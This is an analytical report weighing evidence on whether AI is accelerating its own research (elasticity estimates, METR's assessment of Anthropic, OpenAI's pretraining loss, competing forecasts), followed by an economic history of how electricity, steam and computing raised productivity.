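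To estimate the elasticity, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The companies bought so much more of it per employee that its share of their research costs rose, which is how a buyer behaves when one input can easily replace another. On this reading the elasticity is 2.58, high enough for an explosion to be possible.

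Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis with a different input, the number of experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models grew faster than computing prices fell, so each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's pay. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as people do with something they cannot replace. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in their economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

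The two results disagree because they rest on different assumptions about which experiments are useful. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, they can run more and more experiments as computing gets cheaper. But if they need near-frontier runs, the growing size of frontier models keeps using up the gain. With fixed hardware, this difference determines whether a growing population of AI researchers would have enough useful experiments to run.

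The data cannot show which of these views is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. An error in this fraction would not matter if the true fraction stayed constant, but any change in it over time would distort the results. The estimate based on frontier experiments is especially fragile, because the assumption keeps the number of those experiments constant.

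Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think that AI researchers could get round a shortage of computing power. More efficient algorithms let the same computers run more experiments. Small models can also help researchers predict how larger ones will turn out, as when OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. A large AI workforce could also check code for mistakes before each run and stop unpromising experiments early. These are good reasons to expect progress to continue, but they do not show that it would accelerate.

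There is also evidence that gains from better algorithms have depended on bigger computers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without later inventions. Tadepalli reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but that improvements that did not depend on model size contributed a factor of only about 2.6. If researchers could not keep building larger models, many of the usual gains might disappear. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large computers because they expected to have larger ones, and might have found different methods if computing power had stayed fixed.

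Training time is a smaller obstacle. A new model can take months to train, which would set a minimum length for each round of self-improvement. But a company that makes training 30 times as efficient could use part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train with ten times as much effective computing power. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

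Computing power will keep growing, because better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. The world's AI computing capacity has recently been doubling about every seven months. Researchers use models that assume fixed hardware to test whether better software alone could sustain the acceleration. Even if it could not, AI self-improvement might still accelerate while companies keep buying computers, but no faster than they can build chip factories and power stations.

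### Can progress accelerate when ideas get harder to find?

Chollet's claim that science advances only linearly, even though its resources keep growing, depends heavily on the unit used to measure progress. Thorstad cites a survey of computer chess and Go in which computing power grew exponentially while Elo ratings rose by a roughly constant amount each year. But each 400-point gain in Elo multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten, so a steady rise in points is an exponential rise in that ratio. Transistor counts under Moore's law would also appear to grow linearly if measured in doublings.

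The loop depends on growth in software efficiency, which feeds back into research. A study of 231 language models, which Tadepalli uses, found that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This is much faster growth than a rise by the same amount each year. If efficiency had risen only that slowly while research effort multiplied, r would be close to zero and Chollet would be right about AI.

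Thorstad argues more broadly that research gets harder as it proceeds, like fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. He points out that the growing difficulty comes from the problem rather than the researcher, so handing the work to AI cannot remove it. He also argues that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many cycles of self-improvement.

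The growth model already includes this decline, as β. Thorstad is right that small effects compound, but the growth of the AI workforce compounds as well. Over ten doublings, that growth alone would make progress 64 times as fast. With β = 0.5, ideas also become 32 times harder to find, so progress ends up twice as fast. With β = 0.8, they become 256 times harder to find, and progress ends up a quarter as fast.

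His argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. So even when almost all of AI research is automated, the last human task can still limit its speed. Tadepalli's measure of the tasks passing from people to AI addresses this directly, but it rests on the assumption that longer tasks differ from shorter ones mainly in length. If the last few tasks require some kind of judgement that AI does not acquire along the way, the trend will stop before it reaches them.

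### Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad also examines the two best-known philosophical arguments for an explosion. David Chalmers argued in 2010 that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, so if one generation of AI is 10 percent more intelligent than its predecessor, the next will be at least 10 percent more intelligent than that. If each generation takes the same amount of time, intelligence grows exponentially, which corresponds to an r of 1 that never falls in the growth model.

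Chalmers supported this with the example of Alan Turing. He argued that the difference between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet it enabled Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this example comes from a single moment near the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. The second objection barely weakens the modern version of the argument, which depends only on skill at AI research. The first still applies to every estimate of r, because each is based on past progress and provides little evidence about AI a million times more efficient.

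Bostrom's version divides the effort put into improving AI by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it further. In the growth model, R^λ corresponds to effort and A^β to recalcitrance. Bostrom gave reasons why recalcitrance might stay low. For example, if the first human-level AI were a computer copy of a human brain, engineers could soon simplify it and run it faster. An AI trained on a small collection of texts could also improve by reading a large library. Thorstad finds these scenarios plausible but thinks Bostrom drew too strong a conclusion from them, because a few quick improvements do not amount to a sustained intelligence explosion. Bostrom himself accepted that improvements to copied brains might soon bring diminishing returns.

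Thorstad shows that neither philosopher established that growth would keep accelerating. The later estimates of r supply much of the missing evidence, but they are too close to 1 to clearly favor either side.

### Limits outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main limits lie outside the AI system. This is a weaker objection to self-improvement than to rapid progress in medicine, because most AI research experiments run on computers the developer already controls.

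A shortage of data may, however, severely limit which abilities self-improvement produces. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration in which AI rapidly gets better at designing algorithms, writing software and proving theorems, while its broader abilities improve slowly for lack of suitable data. In that case, an explosion in algorithmic efficiency would have much less effect on the rest of the economy. This gap might not last, since a system that excels at AI research could discover how to learn from far fewer examples and so overcome the data shortage.

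Politics can also limit the loop. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If the loop relies on more computing power, such cancellations will slow it however good the algorithms become.

### How far could improvement go?

With r at 1.2, the growth equation gives infinite efficiency after about 15 times the first doubling time. No physical system can reach infinite efficiency, so the equation must stop applying before then. Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 paper that calculated that the world's population would become infinite in 2026 if the trend at the time continued. The trend had been real, but growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

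In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect self-improving AI to follow an S-shaped curve as well, because obstacles usually slow growth in finite systems long before it approaches infinity. They say nobody knows where the curve for AI research will begin to flatten. Physics rules out unlimited growth, but it gives no reason to expect AI to stop near the level of its human designers.

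Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how much room AI has to improve. They assume that the first AI able to automate all AI research will take about 10^28 computing operations to train. A person's brain performs roughly 10^24 over a lifetime of learning, so matching human efficiency would be a ten-thousandfold improvement. They think AI could then go much further, because human learning is far from ideal. People spend most of their time on things unrelated to their work, their nerves carry signals slowly, and they have to share what they know through speech and writing.

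Altogether, they estimate that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before reaching its limits. They admit that the estimate involves a good deal of guesswork. For comparison, the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen about 700-fold by 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Even the lower estimate is more than a thousand times the improvement developers achieved in those seven years.

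A millionfold gain in efficiency would not make AI a million times more intelligent. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that it might provide a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable than before. Such a workforce would fit the definition of superintelligence if its abilities were broad enough. It would still fall well short of the machines Thorstad argues against, which would exceed people in intelligence as much as people exceed mice. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Genewein and colleagues say that even an AI far above human level might be unable to cure ageing or restore the climate.

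## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Whether a loop of self-improvement has begun depends on how much AI helps the people who build it. Researchers have tried to measure this help by counting code, timing tasks, judging research results and tracking how fast new models improve. These methods can produce very different estimates for the same company.

Suppose an engineer spends half of each day writing code and the other half planning experiments and studying the results. An AI agent takes over the coding and produces eight times as many lines. With half a day free, she can run twice as many experiments, but she was already running the most promising ones, so she makes only 20 percent more useful discoveries. If half of her company's progress comes from buying more computers, its models improve 10 percent faster.

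Model improvement matters most for the loop, but it is the hardest measure to link to AI, because better data and bigger computers also improve models. Benchmarks of research skill are easier to interpret, but METR (2026) points out that most have no human score for comparison, or have one only for 8 or 40 hours of work. METR also notes that the problems in these benchmarks often differ from those that leading companies face.

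### Do programmers work faster with AI?

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI use on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

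The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because AI tools have changed so much. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described newer data suggesting that AI now speeds developers up. METR also considers the effect very difficult to measure accurately by experiment. The developers who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to work without it, so a trial without them will understate the gain.

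The gap between the developers' beliefs and their recorded times is still a reason to distrust surveys. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, METR had doubts about the wording, and earlier research had shown that people answer such questions poorly.

Timing a task can also mislead if the result is not good enough to use. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study of code changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. About half of the changes that passed the automatic tests would not have satisfied the software's maintainers.

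### What does eight times as much code mean?

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. Favaro and Clark call the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. The figure also leaves out the time people spend checking the code, and human review has become a bottleneck at the company.

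Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless thinks the figure implies a large gain (Kwa, 2026). If coding took half of a researcher's time and every piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that researchers found uses for extra code without doing much more of everything else. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work were 1 and the two had equal weight, eight times as much code would make a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

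Kwa concludes that Anthropic's researchers are plausibly more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. The calculation depends on how many lines of code Claude uses for a given job. If it used twice as many as a person, the real increase in code would be fourfold and the productivity gain would fall to twofold.

Anthropic's tests of specific research skills are more informative than its line counts. The company asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Favaro and Clark warn that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the result is no reason to expect the same speedup in real training runs.

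In another test, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could achieve if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

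Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement by taking 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showing Claude only the earlier work, and asking what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. This second copy preferred the suggestion 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview. But on 127 other occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time, so Claude seems better at catching mistakes than at improving on good decisions.

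### Is Anthropic improving its models faster?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on unreleased models, staffing and computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

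The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may mean that the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

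METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Outsiders can therefore examine the evidence that progress sped up, but not most of the evidence about why.

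*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's comment thread, offers a different explanation for why Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025. OpenAI's models had a similar change in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering and its rate of improvement about doubled. Nobody credited AI agents with that change, because they were not yet good enough to have caused it. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning later.

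Epoch AI also found that the earlier acceleration coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. One of its four measures, based on a coding benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent training has not focused on those conditions.

METR accepts that causes other than AI probably influenced the change in late 2025. It disagrees with nostalgebraist about why progress has stayed fast since then, and outsiders would need the redacted evidence to judge that.

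If METR is right, researchers must have become much more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in this study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*:

1. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If each had contributed half of the old pace and computing grew no faster, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
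2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of computing for experiments is unchanged, doubling the pace of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour.

Cotra (2026) gives a very uncertain estimate of about tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. The staff reports lend the estimate less support than they seem to, because METR's trial showed that such reports can be very inaccurate. Cotra's estimate also assumes that AI caused the acceleration.

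### Why did OpenAI's pretraining loss fall?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model's loss measures how badly it then predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the company's internal code (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

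If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a model with a loss of L typically assigned the correct next piece of text a probability of e^(−L). That probability is 37 percent for GPT-3.5, 40 percent for GPT-4 and 47 percent for the model with a loss of 0.76.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a paper for METR, fitted two straight lines to the loss data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of training, would have predicted a slowdown. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent pace, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months.

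The figure is sevenfold partly because the earlier decline was so slow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that period, but mostly through later stages of training. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 also had roughly equal losses, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149. A sevenfold change in the pace of pretraining therefore amounts to much less than a sevenfold change in the pace of AI progress.

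The measurement may be imperfect. OpenAI acknowledges that it used little test data, and the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can alter the loss without any change in ability. That change came too early to explain the fall in 2026, but it could have distorted the older trend.

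LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks in *gw's Shortform* that ordinary human research could explain the drop. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and used computing power it had previously been unable to exploit. This explanation fits the timing and does not require AI to have done any of the research.

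Better data may also have helped. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of datasets and methods dating from 2019 to 2025. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency, while better model designs and training methods accounted for a 3.7-fold gain. Their models were far smaller than OpenAI's, but the result shows that loss can fall without new algorithms.

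General capability scores have not shown the same speed-up. In a note of 5 December, METR researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use more output tokens, the pieces of text they produce. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR presents this only as a hypothesis. The loss data are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that AI was the reason.

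### Can AI invent a better method?

A company can do research much faster if AI runs experiments that people have chosen, even if AI rarely has a good new idea. Favaro and Clark write that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose the goals.

*What will be left for us to work on?* describes a test of invention that Narayanan's team was running in July 2026. Agents receive a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that human researchers have studied but not yet made public, so the agents cannot look up the answer. People who have thought about the problem for months can judge the agents' work. The team chose somewhat open-ended problems so that the test would cover judgement and creativity as well as engineering.

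Some inventions, such as new training methods, are easier to evaluate because a computer can measure whether they work. But each attempt may take hours of computing, so a model cannot make up for weak ideas with thousands of quick guesses, as it can when a proof checker checks the answers.

### What do the two sides conclude?

METR's estimate led the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, to bring its forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They put the chance that AI will outperform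 top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, had previously given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The change relies heavily on one study whose key evidence is secret. The group has also overestimated the pace before. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted speed, a figure later raised to about 75 percent. But METR's estimate also surprised people who had expected less. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

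Clark's estimate of a 60 percent chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028 is more cautious than these forecasts. He and Favaro argue that AI can greatly speed up research without becoming a brilliant scientist. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Between them, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. They accept that more training might never produce good research judgement, but they think AI will probably acquire it as it has acquired other skills.

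Narayanan draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same division of labour. In the July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he accepted that self-improvement might soon make AI much faster and more efficient, because computers can easily check those qualities. Creativity is harder to test and so harder to train. People also change how they think about a problem while they work on it, which is why sleeping on it can help, and he thinks current AI cannot change its thinking in this way. He called these ideas hypotheses that still need testing.

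Narayanan also estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineering before AI. If the rest takes as long as before, even instant coding would make the whole job only one and a half times as fast. Non-coding work may delay AI research less than it delays commercial software, since researchers don't have to consult customers about each experiment.

Narayanan makes an exception to the normal-technology framework for a break with the past such as self-improvement, but a doubling of the pace at one company is not clearly such a break. It could be the start of a loop or a large productivity gain that levels off, and it does not show that r is above 1. The two sides disagree mainly about whether faster experiments can keep progress accelerating while people still supply most of the best ideas.

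### Which measurements would decide between them?

More data on the pace of progress would help test the alternative explanations. If OpenAI's loss fell because of a backlog of human research, the decline should slow as the backlog runs out. If Anthropic's acceleration came from a late start on reasoning models, its progress should continue at the new rate or fall back. Further acceleration without faster growth in computing power or staff would be much stronger evidence of a loop. But steady progress would not rule out a large contribution from AI, because ideas get harder to find.

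To find out how much AI contributes to its research, a company could randomly assign last year's AI models to some teams and the newest ones to others, then have judges assess the results without knowing which models each team used. No team would have to give up AI. The company could also compare training methods from a two-year period, using the same data and computing power for each, to separate the gains from better algorithms from those due to bigger computers. If it recorded whether a person or an AI proposed each improvement, it could see how much of the gain came from AI's ideas.

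Tests of invention like the one Narayanan described would be most informative if researchers repeated them with each new generation of models and used many unpublished problems. They would also need to give human teams the same budget, to show how often people solve such problems. The AI Futures Project's forecast suggests a harder test, in which a team of AI systems competes to improve a model against leading human researchers who have the same computers and time but no AI.

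## How did earlier general-purpose technologies change the economy?

Even if AI speeds up AI research, better models change the wider economy only when people use them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, as it did with steam, electricity and computing. Their argument depends on what caused those earlier delays and on whether AI is the same kind of technology.

### What makes a technology general-purpose?

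In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed the three criteria usually used to define a general-purpose technology: it is used widely across the economy, it improves steadily, and the fields that adopt it make further inventions.

Electric motors met all three criteria for a general-purpose technology: they were widely used, kept improving and led to inventions in other fields. Door hinges are in nearly every building, but they have changed little and lead to few inventions elsewhere. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) quotes Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's description of general-purpose technologies as "opening up new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions".

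A technology that meets the third criterion creates feedback between itself and its users. Suppose a chipmaker halves the price of a processor. A carmaker can now afford to design electronic engine controls, and its orders help pay for the next generation of chips. Those chips are cheap enough for washing machines, whose makers start designing new products too.

The same feedback can cause delay. The chipmaker pays the whole cost of developing a better chip but shares the benefit with carmakers and their customers. Carmakers have the same problem, because their inventions enlarge the market for chips but they get none of the chipmaker's profit. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that both sides tend to invest too little and too late.

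### Electricity in American factories

Electricity is the standard example, largely because of *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a short 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. David wanted to explain why computers seemed to have done so little for productivity, and he pointed out that someone in 1900 could have been just as disappointed by electricity. The light bulb dated from 1879, but two decades later only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery, as *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts.

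*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces what happened in factories through the reports of engineers who worked in them. In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

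At first, factory owners used electric motors only to replace steam engines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old system of shafts and belts. The mill could now take its power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor stayed the same.

In the 1890s, some new factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting across perhaps 40 workshops. A workshop could shut down without stopping the others, and a factory with this system typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1 percent.

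The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. This required five to seven times as much total motor capacity, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, whereas a shared motor could be sized on the assumption that some machines would be idle. But owners could now arrange machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up with a shaft, so materials moved through the factory faster. A breakdown stopped only one machine. With no shafts or belts overhead, cranes could carry heavy parts to any machine, and skylights could light the floor.

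In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that manufacturers often found electric drive raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts. These reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

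Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives electricity's share of the power that drove factory machines, along with productivity figures that the economist John Kendrick compiled. Both productivity columns are indexes that start at 100 in 1879:

| Year | Share of power from electric motors | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
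|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electric motors' share of factory power rose from a quarter to more than half between 1909 and 1919, but output per hour rose by only 12 percent. Over the next decade, output per hour rose by 72 percent, and output per unit of capital, which had fallen for 40 years, rose by half.

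Electricity's share of factory power includes both motors that turned old shafts and motors built into lathes, so it is a poor measure of how much factories benefited from electricity. Nobody collected full figures on which system factories used, but Devine concludes from textbooks, machine designs and the growth of electric utilities that unit drive became the most common system only after the First World War.

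### Why did electrification take 40 years?

David and Wright attribute most of the delay to old factories that still worked. An owner with a sound building and a good steam engine would lose money by scrapping them, so unit drive spread mainly when companies built new plants, as many did in the 1920s. A shoe factory in Maine still used shafts to drive its machines in 1962.

Machine tools also had to change. In 1901 most still had pulleys for a belt and no place to attach a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 percent of their models, but one engineer complained that real progress required a complete redesign. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as only a trend.

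Factories needed cheap power as well. In 1909 companies generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity. Large steam turbines and regional networks then made bought power cheaper, and by 1919 utilities supplied the electricity for 57 percent of motor capacity. Some utilities also taught customers how to use electricity. From 1905 Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free.

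These delays fit Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's account of feedback. Toolmakers had little reason to design for motors while few factories used them, and factories gained less from motors while tools were still designed for belts.

It is harder to show that electricity caused the productivity surge of the 1920s. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a shared cause rather than lucky inventions. Output per unit of capital also rose more in industries that electrified more. But Henry Ford's assembly-line methods were spreading at the same time. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Higher wages gave employers a reason to reorganise work whether or not they electrified. David attributed about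 half of the acceleration in manufacturing to electrification.

### Did steam and computers follow the same pattern?

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and steam took even longer than electricity to have a large effect. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, measured its contribution to British productivity with a method called growth accounting, which adds up two effects. Workers produce more when they have more steam equipment to work with, and the industries that supply steam power or transport become more efficient themselves. The contribution is

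(share of national income earned by the equipment × growth in equipment per worker) + (industry's output as a share of the economy × growth in its efficiency)

For railways between 1850 and 1870, this is 2.1% × 5.9 + 4.0% × 3.5 = 0.26 percentage points of growth a year. Factory engines added 0.12 and steamships 0.03, for a total of 0.41. Crafts compares steam in Britain with computers, software and telecommunications equipment in the United States:

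| Technology | Period | Points added to yearly growth in output per worker or hour |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| Steam | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| Steam | 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| Steam | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Computing | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| Computing | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| Computing | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam contributed almost nothing during the early Industrial Revolution because the engines cost too much to run. In 1830, more than 60 years after Watt's patent, they supplied no more power than water wheels did. A Lancashire textile mill paid about £20 a year per horsepower in both 1800 and 1830, then £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. The cost fell mainly because of high-pressure steam, which required better boilers. Much of the delay with steam therefore came from the technology itself, whereas factory owners were slow to exploit electric motors that were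 already good.

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, an observation that became known as the Solow paradox. Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why people expected so much, since computing was already adding more to growth than steam ever had. American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which adds nearly 0.2 percentage points to computing's measured contribution to growth in the 1970s and 1980s, but that contribution would exceed steam's highest even without the adjustment.

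Productivity growth was nevertheless slow in Solow's time because everything other than computing contributed so little. Output per hour grew by 1.36 percent a year between 1974 and 1990, and computing supplied half of that. After 1995, growth rose to 2.43 percent a year. Computing contributed 1.79 points of that, and the increase in its contribution was enough to explain the whole rise. Of those 1.79 points, 0.77 came from greater efficiency in making the equipment, whereas most of the benefit of electrification came from changes in the factories that used the motors. Productivity growth slowed again in the mid-2000s.

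*General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic, 2005) dates an electrification era from 1894 to 1930 and an information technology era from 1971. Productivity growth slowed at the start of both. The price of information technology fell much faster than that of electricity, but electricity spread faster and more evenly across the economy. A technology can therefore improve faster without spreading faster, so rapid progress in AI may not bring equally rapid economic change.

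Crafts estimates that steam had its main effect about 80 years after Watt's engine, and electricity about 40 years after the first commercial generating stations. The delay may have shortened because science and engineering had advanced, but the figures depend heavily on the starting dates. Counting from Thomas Newcomen's first steam engine, in 1712, would add more than 50 years to steam's delay.

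### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that official statistics understate productivity when a general-purpose technology arrives and overstate it later. A company that adopts one has to retrain staff, redesign its procedures and often write new software. This work is an investment, much like putting up a building, but national accounts include the hours spent on it and omit much of what those hours produced.

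In an invented example, a factory's 100 workers make goods worth $10 million a year. In years 2 and 3, ten of them reorganise the factory instead of making goods. In year 4 they go back to their old jobs, and the new arrangement lets every worker make 15 percent more.

| Year | Goods made | Value of reorganisation | Measured output per worker | Output per worker with reorganisation counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
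| 1 | $10.0 million | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | $11.5 million | 0 | $115,000 | $115,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then jumps by 28 percent in a single year, roughly forming a J on a graph. If statisticians valued the reorganisation at the $1 million of goods given up each year, measured productivity would stay level and then rise by 15 percent.

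Even the 15 percent overstates the gain in efficiency. The factory gave up $2 million of goods to reorganise. If an ordinary investment of that size would have earned $300,000 a year, only $1.2 million of the extra $1.5 million comes from using resources better. A statistician who does not know about the investment would credit the full $1.5 million to efficiency.

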